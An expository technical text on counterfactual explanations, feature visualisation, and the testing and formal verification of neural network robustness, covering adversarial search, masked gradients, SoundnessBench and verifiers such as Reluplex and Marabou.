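A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to be different. The example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) is a loan. The lender refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 and would have made an offer at £45,000. To find such a statement, Wachter and colleagues hold the network's weights fixed and minimise

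λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the real application, x′ the altered one, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. They increase λ until the output is close enough to y′. This is much like DL2's search, except that their loss always rewards a smaller change, while DL2 accepts any input within the distance limit.

One run of the network on the altered application proves the statement about £45,000. It does not prove that £44,000 would have been too little. £50,000 might also not be enough, because a network's output can fall as income rises. Other changes might also get the loan approved. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes the change in a counterfactual as sufficient but not necessary. It adds that the most useful change to report is the one the applicant would find easiest, which nobody knows in advance.

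Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give an invented case with five valid answers. A model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It would accept each of these altered applications:

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
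| A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| B | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| C | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| D | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| E | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

A changes the fewest features, but C is closest by distance. A lender who would rather not mention gender can report C and justify the choice by distance, a standard criterion. Hinns and colleagues conclude that an outside auditor can rarely detect this kind of selection, even with full access to the procedure. They recommend fixing the procedure in advance and making it reproducible.

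A changes income as well as gender, so it does not prove by itself that gender mattered. It would help to run the model on the same woman with an income of €28,000. If the model still refuses her, the refused and accepted applications differ only in gender. Wachter and colleagues infer dependence on race directly from a counterfactual that changes race. This inference is safe if the counterfactual is the closest one, since otherwise changing race back might give a closer counterfactual that also changes the decision. They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

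The image of a deer with the label "truck" is formally a counterfactual too, because it shows that slightly different colour values would have changed the label, but few people would accept it as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues call such adversarial examples "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which the methods for finding counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent.

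*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) attributes the difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples to meaning. An applicant knows what an income is, but a single colour value means very little to anyone. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) instead distinguishes the two by their relation to the true label and by how strictly the input must stay close to the original.

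### How the search affects the answer

The choice of distance can determine which feature an explanation is about. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for changes to these inputs that would bring each prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. After they rescaled each feature by its spread in the data, the main change was to the exam score instead of the grade average, and the search returned 3.5 and 33.1.

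A grade average of −1.6 is also impossible, although it satisfies the query as written. *CARE* (2021) gives similar examples for loans, such as negative earnings, or an applicant who gains a master's degree without getting older. A constraint can exclude such answers, but only if someone thinks of it and can write it down, which is feasible for a form with ten fields but much harder for a photograph.

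*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows that gradient searches from nearly identical inputs can end in very different counterfactuals. It also shows that using a simpler model or adding some noise at the start of the search makes this less likely.

One response is to report several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues restart their search from random values and suggest presenting the different results together. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that even very similar methods produce significantly different counterfactuals, and describes an ensemble that combines several methods to give a more varied set. Such a set gives an applicant more options, but it still describes only individual cases, and whoever shortens it chooses which cases the applicant sees.

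Finding the closest counterfactual would not fully solve the problem, since people often prefer a different one. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study with 20 crowd-workers, whose preferred counterfactuals matched those chosen by closeness in only 63.81% of cases.

### Do counterfactuals help people understand a model?

The evidence from user studies is mixed. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. Participants received no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with a range of values for each feature. When participants could see the model's prediction, only those who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than those without an explanation. Those who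 saw a single counterfactual also did better, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.079).

The differences between the types of explanation were not significant, so the data support a weaker conclusion than Röber and colleagues' claim that ranges are superior to the others. Participants then guessed what the model would predict for further houses, which is a more direct test of whether they had understood it. No type of explanation improved their guesses.

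Other studies have had different results. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals helped people predict a model's decisions but did not reliably make them more confident. In a loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones.

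Ranges may work better, but they are harder to establish. The claim "any floor area between 120 and 150 square metres would give the higher price" covers every value in the range, so one witness, or even a handful, cannot prove it.

### Images optimised for a neuron

Feature visualisation uses the same kind of search to study a neuron or a group of neurons. An optimiser changes an image to make the output as high as possible, instead of stopping at a fixed threshold, and researchers treat the result as a picture of what the neuron or group detects.

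Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much people learn from optimised images. Participants saw example images for one part of a network and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would give 50%. People who saw optimised images were right 82% of the time, and people who saw ordinary photographs that strongly activate the same part were right 92% of the time. With only one example image, accuracy was 65% for optimised images and 73% for photographs. Optimised images were informative, but strong examples from a dataset worked better. The test was easy by design, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of activation.

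Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared how a network processes optimised images and photographs. If an optimised "cat" image shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons as photographs of cats. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers of Inception-V1, an image classifier, the optimised image's activations differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated things did. Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose visualisations show arbitrary pictures while their behaviour on ordinary photographs hardly changes.

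Geirhos and colleagues support the experiment with a theorem. Suppose someone knows a neuron's highest and lowest outputs and the inputs that produce them. For neural networks in general, this is not enough to predict whether the output for a new image will be nearer the highest or the lowest, because many different functions share the same two extreme points. The same is true even of convex functions, which are much simpler. They recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network, not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

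Newer methods try to make the images more realistic. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generated images for ImageNet classes and gave them back to the same network, a ResNet-50. The network assigned the intended label to only 29% of the images from MACO, a leading earlier method. This can happen because a high score for one class does not prevent another from scoring higher. VITAL's own method adjusts an image until its activations inside the network are distributed like those of real photographs. The network assigned the intended label to 99.9% of these images. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, classified 67% of them correctly, compared with 69% of real photographs.

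A study with 58 people also found VITAL's images easier to interpret than those of competing methods. The study does not show whether they are easier to interpret than ordinary photographs, which did better than generated images in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues. VITAL uses real photographs as its target, so a convincing dog in the result may come partly from the photographs rather than the network.

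### Image generators and checks on real photographs

A generator can also keep images realistic. DiG-IN, a method by Augustin and colleagues, searches over the inputs of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) criticises existing generator methods for relying on an extra classifier that must work on noisy, half-finished images. DiG-IN needs no such classifier because it computes the loss from the finished image. In a user study, participants rated 76.0% of its counterfactual images as realistic, against 40.4% for an earlier method.

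Augustin and colleagues also use the generator to study neurons. They searched for two versions of a photograph of a fiddler crab, one that raised a chosen neuron's output and one that lowered it, while penalising changes to the crab. Raising the output added sand to the background and lowering it removed the sand, and the network's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly. Such a pair of images is much better evidence of what a neuron responds to than a single image on which the neuron is off.

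Görgün and colleagues object that when a generator produces the picture, it is unclear which parts reflect the network under study and which come from the generator. A generator trained mostly on pictures of crabs on beaches, for example, might add sand whether or not the network responds to it. Real photographs can help resolve this. In one experiment, Augustin and colleagues searched for images that a CLIP classifier confidently assigned to a class and a second classifier did not. They found waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron" and stone bridges it labelled "steel arch bridge". CLIP made the same mistakes on similar real photographs retrieved from a large web collection. The search suggested which errors to look for, but the error rate was measured on labelled photographs. CLIP gave the label "steel arch bridge" to 14% of ImageNet's own test photographs of viaducts.

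## Why a search that finds nothing does not certify robustness

When a search for a counterexample finds nothing, either the region contains no counterexample or the search missed one. It is often impossible to tell which from the record of the search, because the record can be identical in both cases.

### Upper and lower bounds on the loss

Suppose DL2 has turned a query for a counterexample into a loss. As with the margin, the loss at any input in the perturbation region is only an upper bound on the minimum over that region. If the lowest loss among a million tested inputs is 0.5, the minimum may also be 0.5, in which case the network is robust in this region, or it may be 0, in which case a counterexample exists.

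A certificate requires a lower bound ℓ > 0 such that L(x) ≥ ℓ for every x in the region. Running the network on individual inputs never produces such a bound, because each run gives the loss only at that input. Boetius and colleagues treat both falsifiers and verifiers as programs that search for counterexamples. A verifier is also guaranteed to find a counterexample if one exists, so its failure to find one proves that none exists.

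A very small loss proves no more than a large one. Take the query for a number x with x < 0 and x ≥ 0, which no number satisfies. Under DL2's rules, the loss of x < 0 is max(x, 0), plus the constant ξ at x = 0, and the loss of x ≥ 0 is max(−x, 0). Together they give

|x|, plus ξ if x = 0.

A search that starts at x = 1 can reduce this loss to 0.1, then 0.001, then a billionth, and seem to approach a solution. But at x = 0 the loss jumps to ξ. A program that rounds a billionth to zero would report a solution to the two contradictory constraints unless it also checked them directly.

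This query has no solution, but its loss has no positive lower bound, so a proof has to use the constraints themselves. Robustness queries for a margin of zero or less avoid this problem. The perturbation region includes its boundary and the network's scores change continuously, so the loss has a minimum, which is positive if there is no counterexample. But DL2's `class` keyword uses strict comparisons, so if "truck" ties with "deer" somewhere in the region without ever beating it, the loss for the label "truck" can approach zero in the same way as |x|.

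### Two margins that a search cannot tell apart

Consider two networks with a single input x between 0 and 1, whose margins are

A(x) = 0.5 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9)

B(x) = 0.5 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.9).

Both margins are 0.5 from x = 0 to x = 0.9 and then fall. A's margin reaches zero at x = 0.95 and is negative after that, so every x from 0.95 to 1 is a counterexample. B's margin falls more slowly and is still 0.1 at x = 1, so B has no counterexamples. The query asks for an x with a margin of zero or less, and its DL2 loss equals the margin wherever the margin is positive.

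| Start | Search on A | Search on B |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.3 | Loss 0.5, slope 0: the search stays where it is | Loss 0.5, slope 0: the search stays where it is |
| x = 0.92 | Loss 0.3, slope −10: the search moves right and finds a counterexample | Loss 0.42, slope −4: the search moves right and stops at x = 1 with loss 0.1 |
| x = 0.97 | Loss 0: the start is already a counterexample | Loss 0.22, slope −4: the search moves right and stops at x = 1 with loss 0.1 |

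From any start below 0.9, the two searches produce the same numbers, so someone who sees only "loss 0.5, gradient zero" cannot tell whether the network is A or B.

Restarting from random points makes the search less likely to miss a counterexample. If each start is uniform between 0 and 1, it falls below 0.9 with probability 0.9, so k independent starts all miss A's counterexamples with probability 0.9ᵏ. This probability is about 0.35 for ten starts and 0.005 for fifty. But the calculation requires knowing that the slope begins at 0.9, and for a real network nobody knows how much of the region leads to a counterexample.

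Restarts also become much less effective as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the network has ten inputs between 0 and 1, far fewer than the 784 in an MNIST image, and the smallest of them replaces x in both formulas. (A few more ReLUs can compute the minimum.) A start now helps only if all ten inputs are above 0.9, which has a probability of one in ten billion. After ten billion restarts, the search on A would still find nothing with a probability of about 0.37.

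The proof for B is short. No input exceeds 1, so the ReLU is at most 0.1, and B is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 everywhere. The argument is the same for one input or ten. For A, it gives a lower bound of −0.5, so it correctly fails to prove the property.

### What an empty random sample shows

Random sampling does support a limited statement. Suppose a program draws n inputs independently and uniformly from the region and finds no counterexample. If counterexamples made up a share p of the region, the probability of this result would be

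(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e⁻ᵖⁿ,

which is just under 5% when p = 3/n and smaller when p is larger. So one can say with 95% confidence that the share is below 3/n. A thousand clean samples put it below 0.3%, and a million put it below three in a million.

A share below three in a million can still be more than zero. In the ten-input version of A, an input is a counterexample only if all ten values are at least 0.95, so the share is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. A million random samples would almost certainly all pass, and the bound of three in a million would be correct, but the network would still not be robust. The bound also depends on how the program draws its samples. It is useful if the real disturbances are random and similar to the samples, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately.

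A gradient search provides less evidence than its number of steps suggests. Fifty restarts of a hundred steps evaluate the network 5,000 times, but only the 50 starting points are independent samples, because each later input depends on the one before it. The search therefore supports a bound of 3/50, or 6%, rather than 3/5,000, or 0.06%. A search that always starts at the reference image, as DL2 can with an `init` clause, supports no bound of this kind.

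### Masked gradients

The flat part of A is an invented example of masked gradients, where counterexamples exist but the gradient doesn't point towards them. The flatness can come from the network or from the loss the attack uses.

Flinkow and colleagues tested their small image classifiers in four ways. They drew random images from the perturbation regions and measured how often the constraint held. They then attacked the networks with PGD (projected gradient descent), which takes gradient steps and moves the input back into the region whenever it leaves. One attack used the loss from the network's own training, and the other used the loss from QLL. They also ran the verifier Marabou on a random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds. The table gives some of their MNIST results, averaged over five training runs.

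| Constraint | Training | Random images that satisfy it | Nothing found, training loss | Nothing found, QLL loss | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class scores above a threshold | Ordinary | 99.9% | – | 19.3% | 2.0% | 14.2% |
| | DL2 | 100% | 100% | 62.7% | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| | QLL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| Correct class scores highest | Ordinary | 94.0% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
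| | Gödel | 95.3% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| | DL2 | 84.5% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |

Random sampling makes networks look most robust. With ordinary training, 94% of random images satisfied the "scores highest" constraint, but the attack found a counterexample near every test image.

For the threshold constraint, the attack using DL2's loss found no counterexamples for the DL2-trained networks. With QLL's loss, the same attack on the same networks and images found counterexamples for 37% of the images. Marabou found them for about 47% of the subset it checked and could not decide another 29%. The networks scored perfectly under the first attack because it was meant to increase DL2's loss but ran where that loss is flat. DL2's own counterexample queries avoid this problem.

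The networks trained with Gödel logic show an even larger gap. An evaluation with the training loss would have found no counterexample for 94.7% of the images. With the QLL loss, the figure was 0.3%, and Marabou could not prove the constraint for any image.

*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2025) reports a similar result for pixel changes of up to 0.4. The attack found no violation on a DL2-trained MNIST network, but Marabou proved the threshold constraint for only 73 of 356 images. Marabou probably ran out of time on the other 144 of the 500 images selected. If so, the attack missed counterexamples for the remaining 283 of the 356.

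There are many similar cases among defences for image classifiers. Researchers proposed training methods and preprocessing steps that seemed to stop adversarial attacks, and others later broke a number of them with stronger attacks. Some of these defences had mainly made the gradients useless. Suppose a program rounds each colour value to one of eight levels before passing the image to the network. Small changes to a colour value usually do not change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an ordinary gradient attack fails. The counterexamples may all still exist, and an attacker can find them by leaving out the rounding when computing the gradient, or by using a search that needs no gradients.

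Logit pairing, a less obvious case, is a defence that trains a network to give similar scores to pairs of images. Research in 2019 showed that it can make gradient-based attacks miss adversarial inputs. Flinkow and colleagues cite this work as one reason for choosing AutoPGD, a version of PGD designed to need no manual tuning. Ordinary PGD depends heavily on its settings, and poor settings can make a weak network look robust.

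### DL2's timeouts and its constraint accuracy

Fischer and colleagues do not know whether the 45 queries that DL2 failed to solve have solutions, so each timeout is an "unknown" answer. The running times don't show whether solutions exist either. On MNIST, for example, DL2 solved nine of the ten instances of template 11 in 1.7 seconds on average and timed out after 120 seconds on the tenth. More time might not have helped with the tenth, either because it has no solution or because the search kept returning to the same poor local minima.

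Even a proof that one of these queries has no solution would show little about robustness. Template 6 is a query for an image near the original with one particular wrong label. If no such image exists, an ImageNet network could still give a nearby image any of 998 other wrong labels. Template 11 also requires a probability above 0.8 for the new label, so an image that the network mislabels with probability 0.6 would not be a solution.

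DL2's training results need similar caution. Fischer and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier to satisfy a robustness constraint, which requires the probability of label y to stay above a threshold for every valid image within 0.3 of the original. They report a "constraint accuracy" of 99.96% on the test set (all but four of 10,000 images), compared with 0.00% without this training.

The paper does not explain how it measured constraint accuracy on test images. Training used PGD to search for violations, with 50 steps on MNIST, and the paper mentions no verifier. So 99.96% is most likely the share of test images for which a similar search found no violation, which would make it an upper limit on the share for which the constraint holds. The baseline of 0.00% would be much firmer, because the search would have found a violation for every image.

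The published numbers are another reason for caution. The region around an image includes the image itself, so if y is the correct label, the constraint must fail for every image that the network mislabels. This is because the listed threshold is 0.52 (presumably a probability, since the logarithm of a probability is never positive), and a mislabelled image gives its correct label a probability of at most one half. Constraint accuracy should therefore never exceed prediction accuracy. However, constraint accuracy was 99.96% on MNIST, where prediction accuracy was 99.60%, and 99.91% on Fashion-MNIST, where prediction accuracy was 92.93%. If the settings are as listed, either y was the network's own label for the original image, or the search failed to count violations at unaltered images. If y was the network's own label, constraint accuracy measures whether that label is stable, even if it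 is wrong.

### SoundnessBench: counterexamples that attacks miss

For most networks, nobody knows what a search has missed. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built networks with counterexamples in known places for *SoundnessBench*, mainly to test verifiers. When one verifier reports that a property holds and no other tool can find a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether the report is right. In the 2023 competition, for example, Marabou reported that it had verified every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. No participant had found a counterexample, but the result turned out to be unsound because of problems in Marabou's use of an external solver.

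The benchmark contains 26 small networks of nine designs. Each sorts its inputs into two classes, and the inputs are either ten random numbers or random 5-by-5-pixel images with one or three colour channels. For each network, Zhou and colleagues chose ten reference inputs and picked a random point near the edge of each input's perturbation region to become the counterexample. They then trained the network towards two conflicting goals.

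- At each chosen point, the wrong class should have the higher score, but only slightly. Once it led by 0.01, this part of the loss stopped pushing.
- Everywhere else in the regions, the correct class should win. In each round of training, PGD searched for violations, and the network learned to classify the inputs it found correctly.

Correcting for a new attack tended to undo earlier corrections, so the network trained on the results of the last 300 rounds together. Training also included ten ordinary reference inputs per network, with no planted counterexample, so that developers could not assume "violated" was always the right answer.

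All 260 planted points became real counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues then searched for counterexamples with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, which combines several methods. They discarded the cases in which an attack succeeded and kept the other 206. The attacks also found nothing around any of the 260 ordinary reference inputs. Someone who treated a failed search as proof of robustness would therefore have certified 466 regions, at least 206 of them wrongly.

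The missed counterexamples lie very close to the decision boundary, where the network's label changes. On one network with 25 inputs, the average distance from a planted counterexample to the nearest correctly classified point was about 0.00026, while the perturbation region extends 0.5 in each direction. A cube extending 0.00026 in each direction would fill about one part in 10⁸² of that region. The pocket of misclassified inputs may be larger, because it can extend further in some directions, but random sampling would still be very unlikely to hit it. On a vision transformer with 75 inputs, the average distance was about 0.00073.

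Several verifiers reported that regions with hidden counterexamples were robust.

| Verifier | False "verified" answers out of 206 | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 or 7, depending on how it divides the problem | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 or 4, depending on how it divides the problem | The same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | One with tanh neurons and two vision transformers |
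| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a bug because both rely on a package called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average pooling layer slides a small window over an image and outputs the average inside it. The package assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. In these networks it didn't, and the package gave invalid bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in its interaction with Gurobi, an external optimiser, but the exact cause remains unknown.

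PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou had no recorded mistakes, but they had fewer chances to make one. Neither supports the vision transformers, and neither verified any of the ordinary instances on the pooling networks.

Verifiers also found some of the counterexamples that the attacks had missed. When it split the input region, α,β-CROWN found an average of 65% of them on the two networks with sigmoid neurons. On most of the other networks, the verifiers found few or none within the 100-second limit.

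These results don't show how often attacks miss counterexamples on ordinary networks. Zhou and colleagues trained these networks to hide counterexamples, then kept only the ones that stayed hidden. In a comparison on one network design, no counterexamples stayed hidden when training used only the newest attack or the attacks from the last ten rounds. When it used the last 300 rounds, an average of 5.8 to 10 out of 10 stayed hidden, depending on the setting. The benchmark does prove that a very thorough search can find no counterexample when one exists, even on a network with ten inputs.

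Passing SoundnessBench doesn't prove that a verifier is sound either. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the perturbation region and the ranges the verifiers compute inside the network. The benchmark exposed the fault only when the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%, so a verifier with a smaller error of the same kind would have passed.

### Why people still rely on search

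Search takes much less computation than proof. Flinkow and colleagues needed about three days and 17 hours to train all their networks, and eight days and 19 hours to verify them, even though they deliberately kept the networks tiny and ran the verifier on only a sample of the test images. For a large network, an attack may be the only test available.

An attack sometimes finds no counterexample because none exists. In the table above, the QLL attack found no counterexample to the threshold constraint for the networks trained with QLL. Marabou found none either, and proved the constraint for most of its sample. But the same attack overestimated how often the DL2-trained networks satisfy the constraint, so an attack that is accurate on one set of networks may not be accurate on another.

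Stronger support comes from networks with few inputs. Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, tested a search program on the 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs each, and ten safety properties. The program uses no gradients. It draws random samples, ranks them by an output relevant to the property, and narrows the range of one randomly chosen input around one of the best samples. It found a counterexample in every case that verification tools reported as unsafe. In most of these cases it was faster than the verifiers nnenum and Neurify, often by orders of magnitude.

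This kind of search would do well on the one-input version of A, where one random number in twenty is a counterexample, but it could still fail. If the first batch contained no number above 0.9, all the samples would tie at 0.5, and the program might narrow the range around one of them and permanently exclude the counterexamples. Das and Mohalik write that when their program stops without finding a counterexample, one cannot guarantee that the network is safe.

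The value of a search that finds nothing also depends on what it is meant to rule out. If a strong attack with a large compute budget fails, an attacker with similar methods and resources will probably fail too, but a better attack could later succeed. The evidence is stronger if the search used several losses and random starts, included a gradient-free method, and could find counterexamples planted in similar networks.

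When a network is being repaired, a search can find counterexamples but can't show that none remain. In the procedure studied by Boetius and colleagues, a program finds a counterexample, adjusts the network's weights to remove it, and repeats. Any counterexample is useful, however the program finds it, and their experiments show that a fast falsifier can save considerable time. But the loop may stop only when no counterexample is left, so it still needs a verifier. Das and Mohalik suggest a similar division of work for testing many networks, in which a quick search picks out the unsafe cases and a complete verifier works on the rest.

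## How a verifier proves that no such input exists

A verifier works with the formulas inside the network instead of running it on one input after another. In a ReLU network, the only nonlinear step is the ReLU, and verifiers differ mainly in how they handle it. Some split it into cases, some replace it with looser linear constraints, and most now do both.

The main example here is a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

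C(x) = 0.3 + ReLU(x) − ½·ReLU(2x).

ReLU(2x) is always twice ReLU(x), so the last two terms cancel and the margin is 0.3 everywhere. A program that treats the two neurons separately can miss the cancellation. The counterexample query is a search for an x with C(x) ≤ 0.

### Two linear cases for each neuron

Write t for the number that enters a ReLU and y for its output. Then y = ReLU(t) means that one of two cases holds:

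- The neuron is active: t ≥ 0 and y = t.
- The neuron is inactive: t ≤ 0 and y = 0.

Fixing the case for every neuron turns the query into a list of linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can then decide whether any numbers satisfy them all.

Each of C's two neurons is either active or inactive, which gives four combinations. If both are active, C(x) = 0.3 + x − ½·2x = 0.3. If both are inactive, C(x) is also 0.3. The two mixed combinations require both x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, so x must be 0, where C(x) is again 0.3. No combination allows C(x) ≤ 0, so the query is unsatisfiable.

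A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, which quickly becomes too many to check one by one. Each of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

A mixed-integer program states both cases in one set of formulas by adding a variable that must be 0 or 1. Suppose that t always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The following is equivalent to the encoding that Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe:

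y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ t − l·(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

The second and fourth conditions force y = t when a = 1, and the first and third force y = 0 when a = 0. The encoding is exact, but it needs valid limits l and u for every neuron. In general, these exist only if the query limits every input, as robustness queries always do.

Such an encoding makes it possible to use a general-purpose solver, but the solver still has to choose a value of a for each neuron. Katz and colleagues gave several general solvers eight simple satisfiable queries about the collision-avoidance networks, with four hours for each. Gurobi solved three of them in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, the three it solved were the ones where it could avoid splitting cases.

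### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex, a program built by Katz and colleagues, waits as long as possible before deciding whether a neuron is active or inactive. It gives each neuron two variables, t and y, whose values may temporarily violate the neuron's ReLU constraint. It then repairs one violated constraint at a time, using the simplex method for linear programs.

Their worked example has two hidden neurons, with t₁ = x and t₂ = −x, and the output is y₁ + y₂. The query asks for an x between 0 and 1 with an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0. In simplified form, the repairs are:

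| Violated constraint | Repair |
|---|---|
| The output is 0 but must be at least 0.5 | Set the output to 0.5 |
| The output does not equal y₁ + y₂ | Set y₁ to 0.5 |
| y₁ does not equal ReLU(t₁) | Set t₁ to 0.5 |
| t₁ does not equal x | Set x to 0.5 |
| t₂ does not equal −x | Set t₂ to −0.5 |

The assignment now satisfies every constraint, since ReLU(−0.5) is 0 and y₂ is still 0. Reluplex found the witness x = 0.5 without splitting any neuron into cases.

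Sometimes the repairs repeat without reaching a solution, so Reluplex splits any neuron it has repaired five times. It tries one case and returns to the other if the first leads to a contradiction. It also tightens the limits on each variable as it goes. If the lower limit on t rises above 0, the neuron must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons settled the rest.

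This made it possible to prove properties that case-by-case enumeration could never prove, though the proofs were slow. One property from the background section requires the score for "do nothing" to stay below 1,500 when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total and an average of 37,000 splits each. Reluplex also solved all eight queries in the comparison with general solvers, taking at most 93 seconds per query.

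Marabou, which grew out of Reluplex, uses the same combination of simplex and case splits. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the approach to convolutional networks, a common design for images. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended Marabou so that it writes down its reasons for an "unsatisfiable" answer. Their example is a network that computes h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and then y = ReLU(−2h), where x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. The query asks for y between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof is a tree of case splits with three ends:

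- If the first neuron is inactive, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0. But it is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, y is 0. But the query requires at least 0.25.
- If both are active, −2h is at least 0. But h is at least 1, so −2h is at most −2.

For a contradiction that is less obvious than these, Marabou records a list of multipliers, one for each equation. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding them up gives a single equation that cannot hold. At the third end, with t₂ for the number that enters the second neuron, this equation is

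−2x₁ + 2x₂ − t₂ = 0.

Since x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and t₂ ≥ 0, the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a linear program has no solution. A separate, much simpler program can therefore check the proof by arithmetic alone.

The example doesn't need any splits. The input limits give x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1, so h ≥ 1 and −2h ≤ −2. Therefore y = 0, which contradicts the query. Bound propagation relies on this kind of argument.

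### Interval bounds

The simplest form of bound propagation carries a lower and an upper limit through the network. If each input xᵢ lies within εᵢ of a centre cᵢ, the smallest value of a weighted sum Σwᵢxᵢ + b is

Σwᵢcᵢ + b − Σ|wᵢ|εᵢ,

and the largest has a plus sign before the last term. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0, and the results become the limits for the next layer. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

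The previous section proved B robust with an interval argument, which bounds B(x) = 0.5 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.9) between 0.1 and 0.5 for x between 0 and 1. Over the same range, the argument bounds A(x) = 0.5 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) between −0.5 and 0.5, which leaves A undecided.

On C, the same method does badly. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ½·ReLU(2x). The lower limit on C combines the smallest value of the first with the largest value of the second:

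0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7.

The first term is smallest when x is 0 or negative and the second is largest when x is 1, so no single x produces this combination. Intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same input. In a deep network, such information is lost at every layer, and the limits can become too wide to prove anything.

### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps the link between a neuron's input and its output. Neurons whose input cannot change sign need no approximation, because they are always active or always inactive. For the others, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call unstable, the verifier replaces the bent line y = ReLU(t) with three linear conditions:

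y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

The last condition keeps y on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together the conditions form a triangle containing every correct pair (t, y), along with many incorrect ones. The mixed-integer encoding gives the same triangle if a may take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on y then meet at a = (t − l)/(u − l), and substituting this value into y ≤ u·a gives the line from (l, 0) to (u, u).

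For C, the first neuron has t = x, with l = −1 and u = 1, so its output y₁ is at most (x + 1)/2. The second has t = 2x, with l = −2 and u = 2, so its output y₂ is at most x + 1. The linear program looks for the smallest value of 0.3 + y₁ − ½y₂ under these conditions. It makes y₁ as small as possible and y₂ as large as possible, which gives

0.3 + max(0, x) − ½(x + 1).

This is smallest at x = 0, where it equals −0.2. The bound is much better than −0.7, but it is still negative, so the verifier cannot yet prove that C is robust.

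The relaxed problem reaches this bound at x = 0, y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1. This solution satisfies every relaxed condition and has a margin below zero, but it is not a real counterexample. The second neuron receives 0 and should output 0, and running the network at x = 0 gives a margin of 0.3. A solution to the relaxed problem can assign neurons values that the network would never compute.

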